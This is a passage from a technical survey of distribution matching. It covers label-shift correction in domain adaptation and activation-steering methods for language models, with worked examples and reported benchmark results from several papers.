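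The calculation works only if the classifier flags positives and negatives at different rates. With rates of 55% and 45%, the last step divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in q. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore search for the non-negative weights that best fit the observed predictions, instead of solving for the weights directly.

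An older procedure starts with a guess at the target proportions, uses it to correct each target prediction, takes the average of the corrected predictions as the new guess, and repeats. It needs a classifier whose predicted probabilities are accurate. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) generalises the procedure to labels that needn't fall into a fixed set of categories. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) describes another early approach, which adjusts the mix of the source's class distributions until it resembles the target distribution. The paper's own method uses several sources and tolerates arbitrary corruption in some of them.

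All of this fails to some degree if the cases within each class also change. Suppose the positives in the target are milder cases, of which the classifier flags only 60%. It then flags 24% of the target, and the estimate drops from the correct 10% to 5.7%. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out that the assumption can fail even for changes in disease prevalence, the textbook case of label shift. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed along with treatment, patients' ages and the virus itself.

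### Generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues relax the assumption by applying it to the representation. A representation Z satisfies generalised label shift if

$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every label } y$$

A handwritten 7 and a photographed 7 differ as images, but an encoder that keeps only the outline might represent them alike. If the distributions of representations only have to match within each label, the proportions of the labels can differ between the two populations. A representation that consists of the correct label always meets this requirement, but under label shift it can't have the same overall distribution in both populations.

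The condition guarantees that, for each label, a classifier on such a representation has the same error rate in both domains. If it misclassifies at most 3% of the source inputs with each label, it misclassifies at most 3% of the target inputs, whatever the proportions of the labels there. The developer can measure the highest of these error rates on labelled source data.

The condition itself is harder to verify. If it holds, the target must match the reweighted source, but a match implies the condition only under a further assumption, for example that each label has its own region of the representation and that this region is the same in both domains. In the two-variable example from the previous section, the network that kept the wrong variable achieved a perfect reweighted match, with all weights equal to 1, yet mislabelled the entire target. Reweighting removes the errors that wrong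 proportions make unavoidable, but not those caused by misaligned conditionals.

Wrong weights can also go uncorrected. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that if the source error is zero and the target exactly matches the source reweighted by some set of weights, their estimator returns those weights, even if they are wrong. Suppose training has matched a target with 10% positives to an unweighted source with 50%. The classifier flags half of the target as positive, so the estimate is 50% and the weights stay at 1. Their algorithm starts from equal weights and updates them after every pass through the data, so the weights have to improve before the match is complete. In their experiments, the estimates improved during training but never became exact.

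### Matching within each class

A more direct approach is to compare source positives with target positives and source negatives with target negatives. Luo and Ren proved that under label shift, matching each class this way is incompatible with matching the whole populations, as long as no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Even if the positives match and the negatives match, a population that is half positive differs from one that is 10% positive. A training loss that rewards both kinds of match therefore has conflicting objectives.

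One popular variant, the conditional domain-adversarial network, gives the discriminator the classifier's predictions together with the representation. Matching their joint distribution exactly still makes the predicted class proportions equal in both domains, so it is not the same as matching within each class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that the information-theoretic bound applies unchanged to this variant. The 40% figure from the counting argument also applies.

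#### Why pseudo-labels can entrench errors

Matching within the true classes requires the class of each target input, so developers without labels use the classifier's own predictions instead, called pseudo-labels. If the classifier that flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives is given 1,000 target inputs, 100 of them positive, it flags 90 positives and 180 negatives, so two thirds of its positive pseudo-labels are wrong.

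Matching these 270 inputs to the source positives draws the 180 negatives towards the region where the classifier predicts "positive". In the next round, the classifier is likely to flag them again with more confidence, which makes the error harder to correct. Discarding uncertain pseudo-labels helps at the start but does little once the classifier is confident in the wrong ones. The outcome depends heavily on the initial classifier. One that flags 95% of positives and 1% of negatives would produce 104 pseudo-positives, of which 91% are right, so further training could improve the classifier.

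Some methods also use pseudo-labels to estimate the proportions. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) estimates the target's label distribution from pseudo-labels with confidence above 0.5. Both Tachet des Combes and colleagues and Rakotomamonjy and colleagues criticised an earlier method that took its weights from pseudo-labels, because it was unclear whether the weights were accurate even in simple settings.

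### Transport that handles both shifts

Rakotomamonjy and colleagues developed a method for the case where both the class proportions and the distribution of inputs within each class change. It estimates the proportions without using the classifier's predictions.

1. The program divides the target representations into as many clusters as there are labels. The sizes of the clusters give the proportions, but not which proportion belongs to which label.
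2. It measures the distance from each source class to each target cluster.
3. Optimal transport pairs classes with clusters so that the total distance is as small as possible, which gives each cluster a label.
4. The program reweights the source to the estimated proportions and trains the encoder to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the weighted source and the target. It repeats the estimate every ten iterations.

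The clusters have to correspond to the labels, and the correct pairing has to be the one with the smallest total distance between paired clusters. The pairing is right if, for instance, every target class lies closer to its own source class than to any other. It fails if two classes have swapped positions, as the clusters did in the cell example. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues say they cannot check the assumption after training, because that would require target labels.

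*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) relaxes the match instead of estimating the proportions. The target's density at any point may be anywhere from zero to 1 + β times the source's. With 50% positives in the source and 10% in the target, negatives are 1.8 times as common in the target, so β must be at least 0.8 to allow a perfect classifier. But β = 0.8 also allows a match that puts 90% of the target among the positives, so meeting the relaxed condition doesn't guarantee a good classifier.

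Rakotomamonjy and colleagues compared these methods by training on synthetic images of objects and testing on real ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, in three of their settings with different label proportions.

| Method | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.5% | 78.4% | 83.5% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 68.5% | 59.0% | 80.9% |
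| Wasserstein match, no correction | 68.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Relaxed match, β = 2 | 93.2% | 77.1% | 50.9% |
| Relaxed match, β = 4 | 60.7% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Reweighting from predictions | 78.7% | 78.0% | 90.4% |
| Clustering and transport | 91.8% | 73.9% | 89.0% |

In all three settings, both uncorrected methods did worse than no adaptation. Each repair worked well in at least one setting, but none did in all three. The relaxed match scored highest in two settings, but with a different β in each, and a developer without target labels has no reliable way to choose β. Clustering and transport, the new method, did worse than no adaptation in setting 3. The paper reports that across a larger set of 34 experiments, this method performed better on average than its competitors, and its estimates of the proportions were more accurate than those of the prediction-based method in 12 of 16 comparisons.

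### How large the problem is on benchmarks

Researchers often test domain adaptation on datasets whose labels have similar proportions in both domains, which hides the problem. To expose it, Garg and colleagues took 14 datasets of images, text and tables and varied the proportions of the target labels. They trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 source-target pairs, using 13 adaptation methods.

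The methods often beat a model trained on the source alone when the proportions changed little or not at all, but most did worse than that model when the change was severe. Earlier work had shown this for adversarial alignment. Garg and colleagues found it for other popular methods too, including self-training on pseudo-labels, though a method called Noisy Student was an exception on images. Methods designed for changing proportions, including reweighted adversarial training, also often did worse than the source-only model in the severe cases.

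Their repair combines two known corrections. Before every pass through the data, the program resamples the source so that each label is equally common, and the target so that each pseudo-label is equally common. After training, it estimates the target's true label proportions and reweights the classifier's outputs to match. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions had changed a lot, and lowered it by less than half a point when they hadn't.

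| Data | Source only | Source only, outputs reweighted | Domain-adversarial | Domain-adversarial, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 image datasets, average | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 86.8% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Hospital readmissions | 57.6% | 59.0% | 56.4% | 59.2% |
| Satellite images | 69.0% | 70.3% | 60.1% | 54.5% |

These figures average over all degrees of change, so they understate both the damage and how much the corrections help when the change is severe. On the toxic comments, the only text dataset, reweighting the outputs of an ordinary classifier did slightly better than any form of adversarial matching. On the satellite images, which are also part of the first row, matching lowered accuracy by nine points, and the corrections lowered it further. Resampling caused this second drop, since reweighting alone raised the adversarial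 network's accuracy to 61.6%. Poor pseudo-labels may be the reason, although the benchmark didn't test this.

A later benchmark, *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), separates the two kinds of shift by using simulated data with one known shift at a time. It tests 20 simpler methods, which adapt fixed features instead of training a deep network.

| Method | Accuracy under label shift | Accuracy when the classes themselves change |
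|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 85% | 66% |
| Seven reweighting methods | 83–86% | 64–71% |
| Three optimal transport maps | 57–60% | 81–82% |
| Linear transport map | 73% | 76% |
| Training on target labels | 93% | 82% |

Optimal transport nearly equalled training on target labels when the classes had moved, but lost 25 to 28 points when only the class proportions had changed. Reweighting did little harm in either case, but it also helped little here. The same pattern appeared in language-model embeddings of real text. On newsgroup posts, the three transport maps raised accuracy from 59% to 76–97%. On Amazon reviews, where the label proportions differ, they lowered it from 70% to 62–68%.

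So the developer needs to know which kind of shift is present, and unlabelled data give only weak evidence about that. Lalou and colleagues tested several scores for choosing a method's settings without target labels. The best score had a correlation of 0.71 with target accuracy, but models with nearly perfect scores had true accuracies from 50% to 100%.

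## Steering and representation editing as distribution matching

In papers on steering, the source is the set of activations to be moved, such as those for toxic comments, and the target is the set to be imitated, such as those for harmless comments. The target is therefore the reference population here. The simplest methods match only its average. Others also match its spread and correlations, and the most ambitious are designed to match its whole distribution. A closer match sometimes improves behaviour, but it can also make it worse.

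### Matching the averages

Let μ_S be the average source activation and μ_R the average reference activation. The difference of means adds the same vector to every source activation:

$$T(x)=x+\mu_R-\mu_S$$

As noted earlier, this matches only the averages.

Equal averages limit what a linear classifier can learn, a property that Singh and colleagues call affine guardedness. A linear classifier scores an activation with a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant. If two populations have the same average activation, no such classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant score, for any convex loss, including the usual training losses. This is because the average of a convex loss over a population is at least the loss at the population's average score. Both populations have the same average score, so giving that score to every activation does at least as well.

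Guardedness does not stop every classifier from telling two populations apart. The earlier populations P (half at −1, half at +1) and Q (all at 0) have equal averages, so logistic regression, a standard way of training linear classifiers, learns a score that does not depend on x. Yet a single cut-off still classifies 75% of an equal mix correctly, and a nonlinear rule, such as checking whether x lies in an interval around 0, classifies all of it correctly. The layers after the steered one are also nonlinear, so they can still treat the two populations differently.

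Guardedness comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept such as gender from a model's activations. Suppose toxic activations average 0 along a line, harmless ones average 3, and both are equally common. The standard linear erasure method would send every activation to 1.5. The model could then no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text, and Singh and colleagues point out that it might generate more toxic text as a result. Steering instead moves the toxic average to 3 and leaves the harmless activations unchanged.

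The developer has to choose to move the toxic activations onto the harmless ones, because moving the harmless ones onto the toxic ones would give just as good a match as measured by a distance between distributions.

### Matching the covariances

Populations with equal averages can still differ in how much each coordinate varies and in how the coordinates vary together. The covariance matrix Σ records both. Singh and colleagues derived an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) that matches the averages and the covariances:

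$$T(x)=\mu_R+W(x-\mu_S),\qquad W=\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\bigl(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\Sigma_R\Sigma_S^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Sigma_S^{-1/2}$$

In one dimension, W is the reference population's standard deviation divided by the source's. The average and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution, so this map matches one Gaussian to another exactly. It is also the optimal transport map between them for squared distance. For populations that aren't Gaussian, it guarantees only that the averages and covariances match. If the covariances are already equal, W changes nothing and the map only adds the difference of means.

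Other affine maps match the same averages and covariances. In one dimension, for instance, −W works as well as W. (The paper's proof says that the two constraints alone determine the map, but it takes the further requirement of the smallest average squared change.)

Matching covariances as well as means helped in an experiment by Singh and colleagues on short online biographies. A classifier predicted each person's profession from a language model's activations, and they measured how much its success rate within a profession differed between men and women. With Llama-2-7B, shifting the activations for male biographies towards those for female ones by the difference in means barely reduced the typical gap, from 0.143 to 0.139. Matching the covariances as well reduced it to 0.085, and overall accuracy hardly changed (78.6% before, 78.3% after). Matching distributions suits the goal of reducing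 this gap because the gap is a property of groups.

A second experiment, which classified the sentiment of tweets in two dialects, showed the effect of the label shift described in the previous section. In the most skewed version, 95% of the tweets in African-American English were positive, compared with 5% of those in Standard American English. Moving the activations for Standard American English onto those for African-American English lowered the classifier's accuracy from 90.7% to 64.7%. When half the tweets in each dialect were positive, accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original 84.5%. If the test tweets had the same skew, an exact match would have limited accuracy to 55%, because the error rates in the two dialects would have added up to at least 90%.

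### When a closer match causes more failures

Suppose a single number x determines how a model behaves, and behaviour is good when x is above 0. Before steering, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), so half of the cases are bad. The reference population is N(3,4), which has a standard deviation of 2. Steering by the difference of means adds 3 to each value. The affine map sends x to 3 + 2x, which here matches the reference distribution exactly.

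| Map | Distribution afterwards | Wasserstein distance to the reference | Bad cases | Inputs that end up bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N(0,1) | 3.00 | 50% | x below 0 |
| x + 3 | N(3,1) | 0.80 | 0.13% | x below −3 |
| 3 + 2x | N(3,4) | 0 | 6.7% | x below −1.5 |
| 3 − 2x | N(3,4) | 0 | 6.7% | x above 1.5 |

The exact match has about 50 times as many failures as the plain shift because it reproduces the bad 6.7% of the reference population. The shift produces the same average but keeps the source's narrower spread, so very few values fall below 0.

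If the reference population contains no bad cases, an exact match leaves fewer bad cases than a plain shift. For example, if the developer removes the bad cases from N(3,4), the rest average 3.28. Matching their distribution exactly leaves no bad cases, while adding 3.28 to each source value leaves 0.05%. The result also depends on the widths of the distributions. Going from N(0,4) to the narrower N(3,1), a plain shift leaves 6.7% of cases bad and an exact match leaves 0.13%. But Rodríguez and colleagues describe a source narrower than the target as typical when the aim is to remove a behaviour, so the table shows the more relevant case.

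The last two rows of the table match the same population but fail on different inputs. The inputs that end up bad under 3 + 2x were all bad before steering, while those that end up bad under 3 − 2x were all good. Even 3 + 2x pushes values below −3 further down, so those inputs are anti-steerable, meaning that steering moves them away from the intended behaviour.

### Why the map needs to know which inputs to move

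So far each map has acted only on the source population. The steering function of Singh and colleagues therefore applies the map if the text expresses the source concept, such as toxicity, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged.

Without the switch, the map also moves activations that were already good. Applying 3 + 2x to the reference population turns N(3,4) into N(9,16). Suppose the model's text becomes incoherent when x is above 9. The map raises the share of the reference population above 9 from 0.13% to 50%, while the plain shift, x + 3, raises it to only 6.7%. So the map that matches the reference more closely does more damage when it is applied to activations that were already good.

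Singh and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-2 Large. They gave the model 10,000 non-toxic prompts, generated 25 continuations of each, and averaged the toxicity scores of each prompt's most toxic continuation. They also measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

| What the map matches | Activations it acts on | Worst-case toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
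|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 0.39 | 22.6 |
| Averages | Those nearer the toxic average | 0.33 | 22.7 |
| Averages and covariances | Those nearer the toxic average | 0.29 | 24.2 |
| Averages | All | 0.28 | 23.7 |
| Averages and covariances | All | 0.17 | 54.0 |

Applying the closer match to every activation reduced toxicity the most but more than doubled perplexity, so Singh and colleagues left this version out of their main results.

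In the theory, the switch uses the true label of each text, which can't always be determined from its activation. Suppose toxic texts follow N(0,1), harmless ones follow N(3,4), and both are equally common. Two thirds of the activations at x = 1 then come from toxic texts and one third from harmless ones. The theoretical function moves the toxic ones to 5 and leaves the harmless ones at 1, but a rule based only on x must treat them all the same way.

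In practice, the switch therefore relies on a guess. In the toxicity experiment, the program steered an activation if it was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one. In the one-dimensional example, this means steering everything below 1.5, including 93.3% of the toxic activations and 22.7% of the harmless ones. For the biographies, a small network guessed the person's gender correctly 96.8% of the time. The guarantee of equal averages and covariances assumes that every guess is correct, so it depends on information about individual inputs that neither population's distribution contains.

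Singh and colleagues also used the toxicity map in a way that departs from the theory. They fitted it to the last token (word or word fragment) of complete comments, then applied it at every step while the model wrote new text. They suggest this may be why several other methods reduced toxicity more than theirs did.

### Matching each coordinate separately

The full covariance map is hard to estimate for large models. With 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The formula requires the matrix's inverse, but a matrix estimated from 1,000 examples has none. Activation Transport, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, avoids this problem by treating each coordinate separately.

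Because the optimal map on a line keeps the values in order, it sends the source's 30th percentile to the reference population's 30th percentile, and so on. Activation Transport approximates this map with a straight line. The program sorts n source values a and n reference values b of one coordinate, pairs them by rank, and fits the line by least squares:

$$T(a)=\omega a+\beta,\qquad \omega=\frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-\bar a)(b_{(i)}-\bar b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-\bar a)^2},\qquad \beta=\bar b-\omega\bar a$$

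Here a₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest source value and ā is the average. Fixing ω at 1 gives the difference of means again.

The line always matches the coordinate's average, but it matches the spread only if the two distributions have the same shape. Take source values −1, 0 and 1 and reference values 0, 0 and 3. The formula gives ω = 1.5 and β = 1, so the source values move to −0.5, 1 and 2.5. Their average is 1, the same as that of the reference values, but their variance is 1.5 instead of 2.

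#### Correlations that the method leaves unmatched

Suppose two coordinates are jointly normal in both the source and reference populations, and each follows N(0,1). Their correlation is 0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the reference. If behaviour is good when the coordinates have opposite signs, 20.5% of source cases and 79.5% of reference cases are good. Activation Transport changes nothing here, because each coordinate already has the right distribution. The map with full covariances shrinks the activations to a third along one diagonal and triples them along the other, which raises the share of good cases to 79.5%. Rodríguez and colleagues name joint distributions as a subject for future work.

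When the aim is to remove a behaviour, the method also deliberately leaves the match incomplete. It moves only values within the range seen in the source sample, because a map fitted to a few hundred examples is unreliable outside that range. In the one-dimensional example, this restriction would stop the map 3 + 2x from pushing extremely low values even lower, but those values would stay bad.

#### Evidence that a full match works best

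A strength setting, λ, controls how far each activation moves towards its destination, with λ = 1 moving it the whole way. If matching the reference population changes behaviour, λ = 1 should work best. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma-2-2B towards seven concepts, such as football. The concept was most noticeable near λ = 1, where another model gave a median probability of 87% that the concept was present. At higher strengths the concept faded and the text got worse. When the map matched only the averages, the concept was most noticeable at about λ = 2.5.

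Image generation gave a similar result. At λ = 1, the share of one model's images in a requested style, such as watercolour or cyberpunk, rose from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original description.

Matching the spread as well as the average made much less difference to toxicity and truthfulness.

| Measure | Model | No steering | Averages only | Straight-line map |
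|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | Gemma-2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic continuations | Llama-3-8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | Gemma-2-2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | Llama-3-8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both maps improved the results on every measure, but most of the benefit came from moving the averages.

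### Pairing clusters

A toxic comment may be an insult, a threat or an obscenity. If these kinds occupy separate regions of activation space, one straight-line map may suit none of them. CHaRS, the cluster-pairing method of Abdullaev and colleagues, therefore moves an activation x by a weighted mix of the movements between paired clusters:

$$T(x)=x+\frac{\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,k(x,a_i)\,(b_j-a_i)}{\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,k(x,a_i)}$$

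Here a_i and b_j are the centres of the source and reference clusters, and P_ij is the share of mass that the transport plan sends from cluster i to cluster j. The Gaussian kernel k gives more weight to clusters near x.

The derivation treats each population as a mixture of Gaussians, with a separate affine map for each pair of clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues then approximate to reach the formula. They assume equal covariances within each pair, regularise the transport plan, and use the kernel in place of the probability that x belongs to a cluster.

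Even before these approximations, the theory moves each cluster to the average of its possible destinations, which can by itself spoil the match. If the plan sends half of a cluster at 0 to −10 and the other half to +10, the average movement is zero, so the cluster stays at 0, where the reference population may have no mass.

#### An identity for every transport plan

In *One Vector or Many?*, Illia Makarov asked what the transport plan adds to the difference of means. Let p_i be the share of source activations in cluster i, and q_j the share of reference activations in cluster j. Let D_i be the movement from the centre of source cluster i to the average of its destinations. The identity mentioned earlier is that every plan satisfies

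$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\sum_j q_jb_j-\sum_i p_ia_i=\mu_R-\mu_S$$

The first equality holds because every plan sends a share q_j to reference cluster j. The second holds because the average of the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, is the centre of the whole population.

Suppose that 75% of the toxic activations lie at 0 and 25% at 10, while 75% of the harmless ones lie at 2 and 25% at 6. The difference of means is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. A plan that matches the large toxic cluster to the large harmless one, and the small to the small, moves them by +2 and −4. A plan that spreads each toxic cluster over all the harmless activations sends each to 3 on average, so the average movements are +3 and −7. Weighted by cluster size, the movements average 0.5 under both plans.

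An activation x moves by a mix of the D_i with weights w_i(x), so its movement differs from the difference of means by

$$\sum_i \bigl(w_i(x)-p_i\bigr)D_i$$

If the weights equal the cluster sizes, x moves by exactly the difference of means under any plan, so the choice of plan can matter only where the weights differ from those sizes.

With the settings in the released CHaRS code for toxicity, the kernel hardly distinguishes between clusters. Makarov found that, on hidden states from Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, it weighted the nearest cluster only 1.11 to 1.29 times as heavily as the farthest for a typical token. The average movement differed from the difference of means by at most 2.7% of its length.

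#### Eight equivalence tests

Makarov then ran the original CHaRS code, which steers at every layer, and compared it with adding the difference of means at every layer. To count as equivalent, the two methods had to differ by less than 10% in toxicity and less than 2% in perplexity, allowing for sampling error. As in the earlier equivalence tests, passing is positive evidence that any difference is small. The methods met the criterion in all eight tests, which covered two models, two steering strengths and both measures. The largest measured differences were 3.1% in toxicity and 0.3% in perplexity.

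The CHaRS paper reported 21% less toxicity than Activation Transport's straight-line map on Gemma-2-2B, but Makarov's runs did not show this advantage. Makarov set the margins before the runs but didn't register them, and fitted each method only once. On Gemma, steering raised perplexity 3 to 17 times as much as in the published results, so the set-ups may differ in some important way.

#### A map that does depend on the clusters

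The identity suggests how to build a clustered map that differs from the difference of means. Makarov fitted 32 clusters to individual tokens instead of averages of whole texts, and used a much narrower kernel so that each token moved mainly according to its nearest clusters. At strength 3 (three times the calculated movement), the difference of means removed 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite. Across three random starts of the clustering, the new map left 37–39% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. Out of 3,000 continuations, the number that scored as toxic fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite.

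A map that moved all tokens almost identically, built from the same clusters, also left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from treating tokens differently. The main toxicity classifier was trained on the same collection of comments as the map. Two other classifiers also showed the gain on Granite, but only one of them did on Gemma, and only at strength 3. Makarov chose the settings partly using the final test prompts. Makarov also did not try other ways of pairing the clusters, so optimal transport may not be necessary.

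Broken text can also get good toxicity scores. When the transport plan spread each cluster over many destinations, the same kind of map produced repeated fragments at strength 3. At strength 2 on Granite, this plan left 36% less toxicity than the sharper plan, although the text was already getting worse.

The gains are also weak evidence for distribution matching. A strength of 1 moves the source average onto the reference average, and at that strength the new map's advantage was only 4% on Gemma and 6% on Granite, neither statistically significant. A strength of 3 moves the average three times as far as a match requires. In the one-dimensional example, that means adding 9, which leaves almost no values below 0 but puts half of them above 9, where the text is incoherent. The real models had a milder version of this problem, with the difference of means raising their perplexity by about a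 third at strength 3.

Average toxicity fell, but not every prompt benefited. On Gemma at strength 2, the new map lowered the toxicity score by more than 0.05 compared with the difference of means for 5.9% of prompts, and raised it by more than 0.05 for 4.5%. On Granite, the figures were 10.2% and 7.0%. On both models, about two in five of the prompts whose score changed by more than 0.05 got worse.

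### Flows and transport between samples

Flow matching can in principle match distributions of any shape. In *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026) used it to shorten models' reasoning. The source activations came from reasoning steps in which a model reflected or changed its approach, and the reference activations came from steps in which it carried out a calculation.

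1. The program pairs source activations x₀ with reference activations x₁ and draws a straight line from each x₀ to its x₁.
2. A small network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from a position on the line and the time, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Where several lines cross, it learns their average velocity.
3. To steer, the program starts at the current activation and follows the predicted velocities from time 0 to time 1.

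If the network learned these averages perfectly, the moved population would match the reference exactly. In the one-dimensional example, the moving points can't overtake one another, so a perfect flow would again be the map 3 + 2x, with the same 6.7% of bad cases.

Li and colleagues compared their trained flow with an existing method that adds a difference of means. They used MMD to measure the remaining distance to the reference population, on activations from the same set of mathematics problems that supplied the training data.

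| Model | MMD before steering | After the difference of means | After the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 564.6 | 386.2 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 577.1 | 517.0 | 105.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 652.9 | 539.9 | 60.4 |

The scale of MMD depends on the kernel, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful. The flow came much closer to the reference population than the linear shift did, but it did not match it exactly.

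Behaviour usually improved too. For the three models, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and coding problems was 1.5, 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points higher than with the linear shift, and answers were 3% to 9% shorter. But QwQ-32B, which had the closest match, became less accurate on one set of 500 problems, falling from 92.8% to 91.0%, and its answers there became slightly longer. These figures come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

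Part of the method's success came from a step that the theorem about exact transport does not cover. Activations tended to stall where the two populations lay close together, so Li and colleagues added a second push, calculated as if both populations were Gaussian with independent coordinates. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, this push raised the smallest model's score from 4 correct answers to 10.

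#### Robots that move like the reference population but fail the task

Optimal transport can also work directly on the sampled activations, without clusters or a fitted formula. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that control a simulated robot arm. To slow the arm down, it calculates a transport plan from activations that accompanied fast movements to activations that accompanied slow ones. While the robot runs, the program finds the stored fast activation nearest to the current one and moves the current activation part of the way to the stored one's destination under the plan. A linear classifier determines whether to intervene, so this method also relies on a guess about each activation.

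Moving activations all the way to the target distribution changed the robot's behaviour as intended but could make it fail its task. Khayatan and colleagues therefore move them only halfway by default, so the distributions no longer match. On a set of longer tasks, moving them halfway slowed the robot and lowered its success rate from 96% to 90%.

In a more revealing failure, steering the arm towards smaller vertical movements kept it too low to lift an object into a basket. Small vertical movements are typical of the reference population and good in some tasks, but this task needed a larger one. The readability premise fails here because a movement's quality depends on the task as well as on the movement.

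Khayatan and colleagues say they abandoned linear steering because features were "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable". In the later steps of the network that generates movements, a linear classifier could separate fast from slow activations almost perfectly. But shifting the fast activations along the classifier's direction did not make them resemble the slow ones, because the two distributions had different shapes. The transport method controlled speed more reliably than the difference of means. However, the transport method was applied to the part of the model that generates movements, and the difference of means to the part that processes images and language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching the distribution more closely.

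#### A flow trained without matching

A flow can also steer a model without matching any population. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained one directly on the text the model should produce for each prompt. They tested it on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answer. Another model rates how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is, and these ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 2.

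| Method on Gemma-2-2B | Score |
|---|---|
| Flow trained on desired outputs | 1.025 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.731 |
| Activation Transport, all layers | 0.187 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 |
| Activation Transport, one layer | 0.144 |

The comparison is uneven because the flow has 97.6 million trainable parameters and learned from examples of about 16,000 concepts. Activation Transport matches more of the reference distribution than the difference of means does, but it did no better on this benchmark when both acted on a single layer.

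## What steering does to individual inputs

Most of the steering results in the previous section are averages over many prompts, such as a toxicity rate or a benchmark score. An average can improve even when steering makes the model worse on some inputs. Adding the difference of means moved one much-studied model away from the intended answer on about a third of inputs.

### Measuring the effect on one input

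Researchers usually measure the effect with multiple-choice questions. For example, one question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. If the aim is to make the model more short-sighted, the intended answer is 10 dollars now. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The model's preference m is the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer. The effect of steering on an input x is the change in this preference:

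$$\Delta m(x)=m_{\text{steered}}(x)-m_{\text{unsteered}}(x)$$

An effect of +2 multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 7.4, and an effect of −1 multiplies them by about 0.37. The anti-steerable share is the fraction of inputs with a negative effect. If the effect is +2 on two thirds of inputs and −1 on the rest, the average is +1, the same as if the effect were +1 on every input.

A medical trial can't distinguish these two cases directly. Each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so the trial gives the distribution of outcomes with the drug and the distribution without it, but not their joint distribution. Suppose three inputs have preferences of 0, 1 and 2 without steering, and the three preferences with steering are 1, 2 and 3. Every input may have gained 1, or the input at 0 may have moved to 3, the one at 1 to 2, and the one at 2 down to 1.

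Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt with and without the steering vector and observe both outcomes. To judge those outcomes, they need to know the intended answer, which the multiple-choice datasets provide. When the model words longer replies partly at random, a fair comparison takes several runs with the vector and several without.

### How many inputs move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyse these effects input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with the difference of means on 40 datasets, mostly questions about a model's attitudes and personality. For each input, they measured the model's preference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. They called an input anti-steerable if its line sloped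 downwards. Every dataset contained such inputs, and in several they made up almost half. In some datasets the effects formed two clusters, one of them below zero, which is hard to explain as random scatter around a single average.

Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Each dataset presents the intended answer equally often as (A) and as (B), but steering often worked better for one letter than for the other. Suppose steering raises the preference for the intended answer by 1 and also raises the preference for B over A by 3. The effect is +4 when the intended answer is B and −2 when it is A. The average is still +1, but half the inputs are anti-steerable. Tan and colleagues found a similar bias between "Yes" and "No", usually in favour of "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Correcting for the model's preference for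 a letter before steering wouldn't help, because the bias is in how far steering moves that preference.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets from the same collection. For each dataset, they calculated the vector from 250 examples and tested it at strength 1 on 500 others. They compared seven types of training prompt, which included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or any combination of these. The format of the test prompts stayed the same.

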